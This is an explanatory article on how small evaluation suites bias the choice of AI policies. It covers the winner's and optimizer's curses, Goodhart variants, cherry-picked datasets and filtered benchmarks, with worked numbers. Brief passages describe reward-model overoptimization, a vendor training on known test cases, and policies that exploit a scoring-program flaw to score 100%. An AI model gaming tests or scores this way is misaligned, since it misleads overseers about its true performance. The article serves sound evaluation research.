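# How a small test suite can bias the choice of a policy

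## Choosing a policy from a few test cases

Policy selection is the step in developing an AI system where someone compares several versions and chooses which one to deploy. The versions may be agents from different stages of a training run, rival language models, alternative prompts for one model, or controllers for a robot. Each can be called a policy, the term in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, for anything that turns observations into actions. A policy gets a score on each test case, which may be a task, a question, an opponent in a game or a set of weather conditions. The pool is the large set of cases that a developer would ideally run. The full test is the average of a policy's scores over the pool, weighted by how much each case matters in use.

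Few developers can run the full test on every policy, so they choose a few cases from the pool, weight them, and rank the policies on this small suite. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* that designers of school examinations face the same problem, which they call test construction. A policy can top the suite because it suits these few cases or was lucky on them, and its score then looks the same as the score of a policy that is best on the whole pool.

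### Why developers cut the pool down

Morrill and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, had racing games in mind. An agent in a popular game may meet hundreds or thousands of different players, so a pool of test cases that reflects this variety has to be large. The work of running the full test grows in proportion to the number of cases, and the developer has to repeat it for every policy. The test uses computing power, long cases take hours of simulated play, and some cases need human testers.

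*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), a project that evaluates many language-model agents in one common system, reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of less than two dollars a run. But the cost of a single benchmark evaluation varies by four orders of magnitude, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Near the expensive end, *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of roughly $4,000 for GPT-5.4 on CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop. At that price, a team comparing twenty prompts would need $80,000 to run the benchmark once for each prompt.

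Aggarwal and colleagues responded by shrinking the benchmarks. They kept 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop agents, which cut evaluation time by 84.9%. They used the results of earlier agents to choose a subset that covers the patterns in the full benchmark without near-duplicates. Two tasks count as similar if the agents that did well on one also did well on the other, and those that did badly on one also did badly on the other. The same criterion kept 52 of the 63 tasks in the newer OSWorld2, so it saved little there.

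### From the result matrix to deployment

Morrill and colleagues set out the whole process for racing agents, and it runs much the same way elsewhere.

1. The developer runs a few policies that already exist, the tuning policies, on every case in the pool. The scores go into a result matrix, a table with one row per case and one column per policy. Where outcomes vary from run to run, each entry is an average.
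2. An algorithm, or a person, looks for a few rows and a set of weights that reproduce the full scores of the tuning policies as closely as possible. Those rows are the suite.
3. The developer runs the candidate policies, the ones that might really go into use, on the suite alone.
4. The candidate with the highest suite score goes into deployment.

(Papers on language models speak of source models and target models where the racing work has tuning policies and candidates.)

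Step 1 takes a lot of work, but the developer does it only once and then has less testing to do for every later candidate. This assumes that the suite will also measure those later candidates well, and they often do not exist yet when the suite is chosen. Morrill and colleagues describe two training runs, one that yields aggressive, collision-prone drivers and one that yields polite drivers, when nobody knows yet which kind the game will need. A suite that measures only polite drivers well would be a poor guide if the candidates turn out to be aggressive. The weights can also change. Game designers may later decide that leaving the track deserves a harsher or milder penalty, which would change the full test that the suite was meant to stand for.

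Testing involves choosing the cases and then choosing a policy, and either choice can go wrong on its own. Badly chosen cases give a wrong score even when only one policy is tested. The choice of policy can go wrong even if the cases are picked at random, because the scores are noisy and the highest-scoring policy has usually had some luck. Its score therefore tends to overstate its true value, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

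### Six cases and three policies

We can define the terms exactly with an example small enough to check by hand. The pool has six pass/fail cases of equal weight, and there are three policies to choose from.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| Case 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| Case 3 | pass | fail | pass |
| Case 4 | pass | fail | fail |
| Case 5 | fail | pass | pass |
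| Case 6 | fail | fail | pass |
| Full test | 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Suite {3, 5} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |

Policy A is the best on the full test. But if the developer can run only two cases and ends up with cases 3 and 5, C passes both while A and B pass one each, so the developer deploys C.

There are three ways to measure what went wrong. S is a policy's score on the suite, and F is its score on the full test.

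The score error of a policy is the distance between S and F. It is 1/6 for A, since the suite gives 1/2 and the full test gives 4/6. It is 0 for B and 1/2 for C.

A ranking error is a pair of policies whose order on the suite differs from their order on the full test. On the full test, A is ahead of B and C, which are level, but on the suite C is ahead and A is level with B. All three pairs are therefore ranking errors, even though B's score on the suite is perfectly accurate.

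The selection loss is the best available policy's score on the full test minus the chosen policy's score. Here it is 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6.

These quantities don't always rise and fall together. If the suite consists of case 4 alone, A scores 1, and B and C score 0. The score errors are now 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, which are larger than before for A and B and no smaller for C, but the order is right and the selection loss is zero. Adding case 1 to this suite moves B ahead of C, though the two should be tied. This ranking error does no harm as long as only the winner is used.

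A line of algebra gives the connection. When the suite picks C and A is really the best,

F(A) − F(C) = [F(A) − S(A)] + [S(C) − F(C)] − [S(C) − S(A)].

The left side is the selection loss. The right side adds the amount by which the suite understates A to the amount by which it overstates C, then subtracts C's winning margin on the suite. In the example this comes to 1/6 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/6. Because C won, the margin cannot be negative, so the loss cannot exceed the understatement of the best policy plus the overstatement of the winner. It also follows that an error common to all policies does not harm the choice. If a suite of unusually hard cases lowers every score by 1/4, the two errors cancel and the best policy still wins.

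A developer who will publish the score needs a small score error, but one who will only deploy the winner needs only a small selection loss. Most methods in use are not designed to minimise selection loss. Morrill and colleagues minimise score error. Aggarwal and colleagues choose the size of their subset so that its rank correlation with the full benchmark reaches 0.95, but a swap between two mediocre neighbours in the ranking affects that correlation as much as a swap between the top two.

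### Goodhart's law

People often describe failures of this kind as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He stated it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first paper to contain the law. He wrote that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

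The regularities he meant linked the money supply to national income. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted a monetary target to help control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest record until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart calls his sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation, in a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018) without giving its origin.

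The popular wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In 1997 she wrote, about the auditing of British universities, that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". She was following Keith Hoskin, who had put it almost the same way the year before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call hers probably the best-known version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

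The popular version of Goodhart's law covers much more than the original, which concerns real regularities that hold only under the institutions of the time. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, is explicit that the law is not about spurious regularities. The central banks may also have compared several measures, chosen the one that looked best by luck, and seen it regress, but the law does not describe that error. If C won on cases 3 and 5 by luck, its win is not an instance of the law, because its suite score was never a sound guide.

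### Four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect broadly, as any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. In policy selection, the full test is the goal and the suite score is the proxy. The full test is itself only a proxy for performance in deployment, so optimising for it can cause the same problem. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms.

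In the regressional variant, selecting by an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. If a lottery picked cases 3 and 5, then C's perfect score is half merit and half luck, and the luck helped it win. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, considers this the easiest variant to beat and recommends Bayesian reasoning, which here means discounting a surprising score towards what such policies usually achieve. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Both can be right, because a discount corrects the developer's expectations of C but still leaves C in first place if it pulls every score towards the same average by the same fraction. To put A back in first place, the developer needs more information about the pool.

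The harm from noise depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and ask how well the measure and the goal correlate among the top scorers. With normally distributed discrepancies, the correlation fades extremely slowly, and a higher score remains a favorable sign. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the correlation near the top can turn negative, so that stricter selection makes the result worse. They roughly estimate that, with such thick-tailed errors, even an overall correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%. A pass/fail average avoids the worst of this problem because its error cannot exceed 1, but scores with no upper limit, such as money won at poker, may not.

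In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit. A test suite can have a similar limit. Every strong candidate may get full marks on cases that separate mediocre tuning policies very well, even if those candidates differ widely on the rest of the pool. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A discount fitted to the old policies therefore doesn't help, because they carry no information about the new region. The developer has to run some policies from that region on the full pool, and perhaps pick the suite again.

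Causal Goodhart occurs when the person using a proxy acts on it directly and breaks its link with the goal. Suppose the developer sees B fail case 3 and patches B until it passes. B's suite score rises by 1/2, but its full score rises by only 1/6. In a pool of a thousand equally weighted cases, the same patch would raise the full score by only 1/1000. Choosing among finished policies cannot cause this, because it does not change what any of them does. The developer can guard against causal Goodhart by judging the patched policy on held-out cases, which have played no part in any decision.

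In the adversarial variant, a second party exploits the proxy for its own aims. A vendor who learns that a buyer tests on cases 3 and 5 can train a model on those two and submit it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this situation with a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. People then alter their own data, at some expense, to obtain a better prediction. The paper's correction calculates in advance how much people will gain from manipulation and adjusts the formula to undo its effect. For a test suite, the simpler defence is to keep the cases secret.

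Some readers doubt that the four kinds belong under one name. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind seems foreign to the original law, and that any natural definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. This breadth matters in practice. Suppose that C gets a perfect score on the suite but passes only half the cases it meets in use. A lottery may have drawn cases that happened to suit C. The suite may date from an earlier generation of policies that behaved differently. The developer may have patched C on cases 3 and 5, or an outside supplier may have done so on purpose. "Goodhart's law" fits all of these explanations, but they need different remedies. Keeping the cases secret stops the supplier but has no effect on the lottery. Adding cases from the pool reduces the effect of luck but offers no protection if the supplier learns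 those cases too.

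## Why the best score on a small suite is too high

Suppose the suite is a random sample of the pool, with every case equally likely to be included. A policy's suite score S is its full-test score F plus an error that averages zero over all the suites that could have been drawn. S is therefore a fair estimate of F for any policy that the developer names in advance. But the highest S tends to be too high, because a favourable error helps a policy get the highest score.

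*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same problem for consultants who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A study to produce these estimates might cost $50,000, whereas calculating the true values might cost millions. A client who always follows the recommendation will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The older term, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has very likely underestimated the cost. Gelman (2026) remarks in *The optimizer's curse* that the two curses have a similar mathematical structure. He and two colleagues had independently reached a related result for trees of many two-way decisions, which they published in 2007.

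The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Let w be the policy that wins on the suite and b the policy that is truly best. Then

S(w) − F(w) ≥ S(w) − F(b) ≥ S(b) − F(b).

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as w on the full test, and the right one holds because w scored at least as high as b on the suite. The lottery doesn't affect which policy is truly best, so the last expression averages zero, and the winner's error therefore averages zero or more. The argument doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors or that the policies' errors are independent.

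### Sixteen equal policies

The size of the effect depends on the distribution. Suppose each of 16 prompts would pass 60% of a very large pool of cases. The standard error, the typical size of the error in a pass rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true pass rate p and n cases. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, it is √(0.24/20), or about 0.11.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 16 lies on average about 1.77 standard errors above zero. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give this constant and write it κ₁₆. The expected score of the winner is

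0.60 + 1.77 × 0.11 ≈ 0.79.

So the developer sees a score of 79% on the suite for a prompt that passes 60% of the pool. With 400 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.024 and the winner's expected score falls to 64%.

The constant grows quickly at first and then slowly. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, are 0.56 for two alternatives, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With 20 cases, comparing four of the prompts inflates the best score by 11 points, and comparing all sixteen inflates it by 19. Textbooks often replace the constant with √(2 ln K) for K policies, but Hu and Tang warn that this works only for large K. For four policies, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

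K counts every policy whose suite score could have made it the winner, including those the developer has since discarded, but not every policy that somebody might have written. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) relies on this distinction. Its coding agents freely write programs called kernels, which are functions a statistical model uses to measure how similar two inputs are. There is no practical limit to the programs they could write, but they never see the validation tasks on which the system later compares the finished ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound on the error from choosing among the finished programs depends only on how many there are. The chosen program then gets its final score on separate, sealed test tasks.

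### When all the policies face the same cases

The errors would be independent if each prompt had its own random draw of 20 cases. Usually all the prompts run on one suite, so a draw of easy cases raises every score.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two alternatives of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is too high, in which case the client picks an overestimate because they choose the alternative with the highest estimate. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average.

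For suites, suppose that the errors of any two policies have the same correlation ρ, which is not negative, and the same standard error σ. Each error then has a part common to all the policies, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part does not affect who wins, and it averages zero, so only the policies' own parts inflate the winning score. The expected overstatement is therefore

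κ × σ × √(1 − ρ).

A developer can estimate the correlation ρ from how often the policies disagree. If two policies have the same pass rate p and give different results on a share q of the cases, then 1 − ρ = q / (2p(1 − p)). Two uncorrelated policies that each pass 60% would disagree on 48% of cases. If two policies with that pass rate disagree on only 30%, ρ is 0.375, and the overstatement is about a fifth smaller than for uncorrelated policies. Variants of one prompt may disagree much less. The table gives the winner's expected score among 16 policies that all truly pass 60%.

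| Cases in the suite | Separate draw for each policy | Shared suite, 30% disagreement | Shared suite, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 75% | 69% |
| 100 | 69% | 67% | 64% |
| 400 | 64% | 63% | 62% |

Sharing the cases therefore improves the comparison more than it improves the accuracy of the winner's published score, which still contains the common part of the error. With 20 cases and 30% disagreement, that part has a standard deviation of about 7 points and can raise or lower the score.

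### A wrong report and a wrong choice

Gelman stresses that the curse means a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, not that the optimizer is making bad decisions. In the extreme case of the 16 equal prompts, the reported 79% is 19 points too high, but the selection loss is zero because every other choice would have been just as good.

A wrong choice matters only if the policies differ in their true pass rates. Suppose that policy A truly passes 5 points more of the pool than policy B, and that they disagree on 30% of cases. A then passes where B fails on 17.5% of the pool, and B passes where A fails on 12.5%. In a suite of 20 cases, these shares average 3.5 and 2.5 cases, so a couple of unlucky draws can put B ahead. The difference between the two suite scores has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of √((0.30 − 0.05²)/20), or about 0.12. By the normal approximation, B scores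 higher about 34% of the time, counting a tie as half. With 400 cases, the standard deviation is 0.027, and B scores higher about 3% of the time.

The expected selection loss is the gap times the chance of picking the wrong policy. With 20 cases this is 0.05 × 0.34, or 1.7 points. A larger gap makes a wrong choice worse but also less likely. With 20 cases and this much disagreement between the policies, the expected loss peaks at roughly 2 points, when the gap is about 9 points. If the two policies were equally good, the loss would be zero, but the winner's score would still be almost 5 points too high.

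Smith and Winkler tabulated both effects for three alternatives with equally spaced true values and independent estimates. If the spacing is one standard error, the highest estimate belongs to the best alternative 73% of the time, and on average it overstates the value of its alternative by 0.54 standard errors. If the spacing is two standard errors, the choice is right 92% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.21 standard errors. The figures for this overstatement, or disappointment, come from their 2007 correction, because a simulation error made the original ones too low (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case). On a suite of 20 cases, one standard error is about 11 points, so if three policies were spaced 11 points apart, the best one would usually win, but the winning score would be about 6 points too high on average.

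### How much of a lead is real

In practice the candidates differ by some unknown amount, and the developer sees only that one of them scored highest. Hu and Tang divide its lead into a real part and a part due to luck. They study language-model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that improve the score on a small set of tasks, but their first proposition applies to any single choice among several candidates.

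The model has three components:

- The true scores of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the true spread.
- Each measured score adds an error that all the candidates share.
- Each measured score also adds an independent normal error of the candidate's own, with standard deviation e.

The measured scores then differ from one another with variance s² + e². The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is κ√(s² + e²), and the share of it that is real is

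s² / (s² + e²).

The rest, a share of e² / (s² + e²), is the winner's curse. Animal breeders call the same rule the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds from just the cows that give the most milk, their daughters exceed the herd average by only a fraction of their mothers' lead.

If the true spread is 5 points and the error is 11 points, as it is with 20 separate cases per policy, the real share is 25/(25 + 121), or about 17%. The next table shows this calculation for 16 candidates with true pass rates around 60%. Its last column is the selection loss, given that the truly best candidate is on average 8.8 points above the mean.

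| Cases | Real share of the lead | Measured lead over the average | Real lead | Overstatement | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 21.3 points | 3.7 | 17.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 51% | 12.4 points | 6.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 81% | 9.8 points | 7.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Choosing a policy by its score on 20 cases is better than choosing at random by 3.7 points on average, but the winner's measured lead is more than 21 points. Winners on longer suites have smaller measured leads but are better policies. A developer who compared the winning scores from a 20-case suite and a longer one, ignoring the number of cases, would prefer the worse way of choosing.

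On a shared suite, only the candidates' own errors count, so e is smaller. Hu and Tang estimate e from the results on individual cases. For candidates of similar quality, e² is about half the share of cases on which two of them disagree, divided by the number of cases. With 30% disagreement and 20 cases, e is 8.7 points, and the real share rises from 17% to 25%.

The fraction also gives a better estimate of a policy's true score, because adding only the real share of the policy's lead to the average removes the share expected from luck. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It can reverse the order of two policies only if they faced different numbers of cases. Suppose that policies average 60% with a true spread of 5 points, and that one passes 8 of 10 cases while another passes 75 of 100. The real share of the lead is 9% for the first policy and 51% for the second, so their estimated true scores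 are about 62% and 68%, and the second is probably the better policy.

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of scepticism more generally, combining each new estimate with a prior one. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. For a test suite, the average and spread of the candidates' scores give a rough estimate of these distributions, which is less reliable when there are fewer candidates. The formula also assumes a normal distribution. In tests where language models rewrote their own instructions, Hu and Tang found that the formula overstates the real share when a few rewrites are catastrophically bad.

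Even a single candidate can cause the curse if the developer adopts it only when it beats the policy already in use. Hu and Tang consider a candidate that is truly worse by e, where e is now the standard error of the measured difference. It looks better than the existing policy about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured advantage is too high by 1.53e on average. If e is 11 points, a developer who adopts the candidate measures an average gain of about 6 points, although the candidate is actually 11 points worse.

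### Regressional Goodhart and its limits

The winner's curse on a randomly drawn suite is an instance of regressional Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) counts overfitting to a finite sample as a special case of Goodhart's law. It also derives the shrinkage formula for reward models, networks that stand in for human judges when a language model is trained. If the true score is normally distributed and the independent noise is either normally distributed or confined to a small range, the expected true score rises linearly with the measured score, with slope s² / (s² + e²) in the notation used here.

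If regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism at work, the expected true score would rise in a straight line with the measured score, so stricter selection could bring disappointing gains but no losses. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the score from a reference model that stood in for the truth first rose with the measured score and then fell. They conclude that either the noise broke the assumptions behind the straight line or another kind of Goodhart effect was present, and they hold extremal Goodhart mainly responsible. Likewise, if policies with higher suite scores do worse on the full test, and the suite's errors meet those assumptions, then chance in which tests were drawn cannot be the whole explanation.

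El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove theorems about how well-behaved the errors have to be. They consider only the candidates whose measured score exceeds some cut-off, and then raise the cut-off. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, further selection on the measure stops helping the goal. In the strong form, further selection harms the goal, because among the top scorers a higher measured score goes with a lower value of the goal.

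Which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, the gap between measure and goal. The tail describes how fast the probability of very large errors falls as they grow. Suppose two candidates both reach a cut-off of 10, one with a true value of 0 and the other with a true value of 1. The first needed an error of at least 10, and the second needed an error of at least 9.

With a power-law error, very large values are fairly common, and errors above a given level exceed it by a fixed proportion on average. If that proportion is one half, the worse candidate's error averages 15 and the better one's 13.5. Their measured scores then average 15 and 14.5, so the worse candidate looks better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that for a goal with an upper limit, this produces a negative correlation between the goal and the measured score among the highest scores, as low as −1/2 for some power laws. As the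 cut-off score rises, the expected value of the goal first rises, then falls back to what it would have been without selection.

With an exponential error, the average excess over the cut-off is the same however large an error a candidate needs to reach it. Both candidates therefore finish equally far above the cut-off on average, the correlation among the top scorers is exactly zero, and the expected goal stays flat. With a normal error, the average excess shrinks as the required error grows. The better candidate needs a smaller error, so it still tends to finish higher, and the correlation stays positive.

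If the goal follows a power law with a heavier tail than the discrepancy, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extremely good candidate than from an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the measure then becomes almost perfect among the highest scores.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. For the normal case it introduces the term "benign", meaning that the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero but the expected goal rises without limit, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If the two have zero covariance, the expected goal rises at the rate s² / (s² + e²), the same fraction as before. A fair lottery guarantees zero covariance, because every policy's error averages zero whatever its true score. Other kinds of dependence can be much worse. In one example,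 the discrepancy follows a power law and tends to be large where the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail.

None of the heavy-tailed results can apply literally to a pass rate, because its error is bounded. If the pass/fail cases come from a fair lottery, a stronger argument applies regardless of the shape of any tail. Each additional pass raises the odds that the result came from a policy with a high true pass rate rather than a low one, at every score and for every mixture of candidates. With suites of equal size, a higher suite score therefore never means a lower expected F, and the correlation between suite score and F among the top scorers cannot be negative. By contrast, if poker winnings per game follow a power law, the average over a suite of games keeps the same heavy tail, and more games only reduce its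 scale.

But a limit on the error does not by itself prevent the strong form when the errors come from something other than the lottery. Suppose 1,000 policies have true pass rates spread evenly between 40% and 80%, and the suite is long enough to measure almost all of them accurately. Ten of the worst exploit a flaw in the scoring program and score 100%, though their true pass rate is 40%. Across all 1,000 policies, the suite score and the true pass rate still have a correlation of almost 0.9, but the top 1% by suite score consists entirely of those ten.

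## How the choice of cases can favour particular policies

The six-case matrix allows 15 suites of two cases. Policy A is the best on the full test but wins outright on only five of these suites.

| Result | Two-case suites |
|---|---|
| A wins | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} |
| B wins | {1, 5}, {2, 5} |
| C wins | {3, 5}, {3, 6}, {5, 6} |
| Tie for first place | {1, 2}, {1, 6}, {2, 6}, {4, 5}, {4, 6} |

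A developer who picks the suite at random and breaks ties at random deploys A only 7 times in 15 on average. Random selection is still unbiased, because each policy's average score over the 15 suites equals its full-test score. But someone who picks the cases after seeing the matrix can make any of the three policies win. Longer suites make this harder. With four cases, B can still win outright (on cases 1, 2, 5 and 6), and so can C (on cases 1, 3, 5 and 6), but on any five cases A wins or ties for first place.

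Few people rig a suite this openly. More often, an author reports only some of the results, benchmark makers keep only the questions that certain models failed, or an algorithm searches for a suite that fits the policies at hand. These practices can favour particular policies even if nobody intends it.

### Reporting only some of the results

Researchers who propose a new way to forecast time series, such as sales or electricity demand, usually test it on three to six datasets, each of which acts as one test case. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compares 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and reports how high each method could rank if somebody chose the datasets to suit it. With three datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could reach the top three. With four, the shares were 46% (six of the 13) and 77%. With six, 77% could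 still reach the top three.

A favourable choice of cases can help a policy with uneven results much more than one with steady results. Informer and TCN, two neural networks, rank anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset. With the right selection, Informer can therefore look like the best method on as many as five datasets, and TCN on as many as six. ETS, a classical smoothing method, has one of the two best median ranks, and its rank varies much less between datasets.

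These percentages describe what a selective author could do, not how many authors do it. A reader of the finished paper would have trouble noticing the selection. Suppose a method and its rival are equally good overall, but the method's lead varies across datasets with a standard deviation of d. If its author tests 13 datasets and reports the four most favourable, the average lead is about 1.07d. A reader who takes the four for a random sample will calculate a standard error of d/2, so the lead appears to be more than two standard errors. Reporting the best six reduces the lead to 0.81d, but it still appears to be about two standard errors because the standard error is also smaller.

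*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of datasets for classifying time series, uses a joke method to show how the choice of datasets can favour a method. The method throws away the first quarter of every series and compares what remains. The results over all the datasets confirm that this is a bad idea, but the paper lists twenty datasets on which the method beats the baseline every time. The paper also quotes real authors who used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets. An outsider cannot tell whether such authors chose their subset before or after they saw the results.

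The best-known study of the problem is *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), though its models are long out of date. It used the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible choices of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 gave different orders for the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, so their scores were probably close together and their order easy to change.

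Another of their examples is harder to explain by close scores. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that read long inputs, four different models win the five tasks they list separately, and none of them leads overall. An author who reported only one of these tasks could therefore honestly name a winner that is not the overall leader.

A fixed list of tasks prevents individual authors from choosing their own, but the choice of tasks for the list can still favour some models. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. This favours models that can read the pieces together. Running the full test would not remove this bias, because it comes from the full set of tasks.

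### Keeping the cases that certain models failed

When strong models pass nearly every case, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and its makers often respond by removing the easy cases. They need some model's results to identify those cases. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, grouped into larger settings called worlds, but frontier models scored too high on them. It ranked the worlds by the average score of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the 16 hardest tasks in each, and built its benchmark from the ten lowest-scoring worlds.

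A filter like this puts the models used as the filter, and models that resemble them, at a disadvantage. Suppose that X, Y and Z each pass 60% of a pool of cases, and the makers use X as the filter. Y is a close relative of X, and its results differ from X's on 10% of the cases, while Z's differ on 30%.

| Cases kept | X | Y (relative of X) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 60% | 60% | 60% |
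| Only those X failed | 0% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Only those X passed | 100% | 92% | 75% |

The three models are equally good, but a developer who used the middle row would deploy Z. The table assumes that X gives the same result on every run. In practice, X will have failed some cases through bad luck and will pass some of them on a second run, so its score will recover somewhat. *APEX-Accounting* filtered with several models at once, which spreads the handicap among them, but a model from a fourth company may still escape most of it.

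Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report some direct evidence of this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered evaluation data with 18 adversary models, treating an example as easy if the adversary got it right. The stronger the adversary, the further the evaluated models' scores fell. In smaller experiments on two datasets collected with a model in the loop, scores again fell broadly with stronger adversaries, but the adversary's own score fell disproportionately. This matches the prediction in the table, though the models are now five years old.

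The last row of the table also has counterparts in practice. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a set of physics problems that keeps only those GPT-5 could solve, because a solution that agrees with the reference answer suggests that the answer is right. The paper acknowledges that such problems probably favour GPT-5's family in an evaluation, and says that the set is for training and not for benchmarking. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for medical conversations in Japanese, keeps only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. This is a sensible check that the questions are harmful, but it also means that some of the five families are already known to respond safely to each question, an advantage that a sixth family does not have.

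One way to reduce the bias is to keep a hard case only if several models fail it. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, does this on the grounds that a failure peculiar to one model reflects that model's own weakness. It also requires evidence that the case is solvable, since a faulty river gauge would make every model fail. A case that the machine-learning models fail can be kept if an established hydrological model predicts it acceptably and the data are physically plausible.

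This is a sensible way to find gaps in what the learned models can do. It's less suitable for comparing them with the hydrological model, because the rule favours cases that the hydrological model handles and the learned models don't. A shared-failure rule also treats the remaining models unequally. In the six-case matrix, cases 4 and 6 are the only ones that two policies fail. A and C each pass one of these cases and B passes neither, although B and C have the same score on the full test.

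The best counter-evidence is in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025). Its benchmark keeps questions whose "fitness", a measure of how well they bring out biased answers, exceeds a threshold. Making this filter stricter, by raising the threshold from 1.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25, left the ranking of frontier models almost entirely unchanged. But the paper doesn't test whether the ranking would change if different models were behind the filter, and according to the table, the choice of those models is the source of the problem.

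### Fitting a suite to the policies at hand

An algorithm that searches for a suite that reproduces the tuning policies' full scores has very many suites to choose from but usually only a few policies to match.

A pool of 107 pass/fail cases contains about 2 × 10²⁷ possible suites of 32. In this example, six tuning policies each pass about half the pool, and their results are unrelated. A policy's score on a random suite has a standard error of about 7.4 points, which is smaller than the usual formula gives because the suite uses almost a third of the pool. Scores on 32 cases move in steps of 3.1 points, and roughly one random suite in six gives a policy the possible score closest to its score on the full pool. About 1 suite in 6⁶, or 1 in 47,000, does this for all six policies.

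That leaves about 4 × 10²² suites that match all six policies as closely as 32 cases allow. A good search will find one, and the match gives the developer almost no evidence about whether the suite is good. Under these assumptions, the developer would need about 35 unrelated policies before coincidental matches ran out. Real policies tend to pass and fail the same cases, which makes joint matches even more common.

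How accurately such a suite measures a seventh policy depends on how closely that policy resembles the first six. If it has nothing in common with them, the suite is no better than a random draw, and the standard error is still 7.4 points. If the six results on each case explain half of the variation in the seventh policy's results, matching the six removes that half, and the standard error falls to 7.4 × √(1 − 0.5), or 5.3 points. If they explain three quarters, it falls to 3.7 points. The suite fits the first six policies equally closely in all three situations, so that fit does not show how accurately it measures a new policy.

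Tuning the suite on some policies also makes it unfair to compare them with new ones on that suite. The scores of the policies used for tuning are almost exact, while those of the new policies still depend partly on luck. If several new policies are all as good as the best tuning policy, one of them will usually score higher by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

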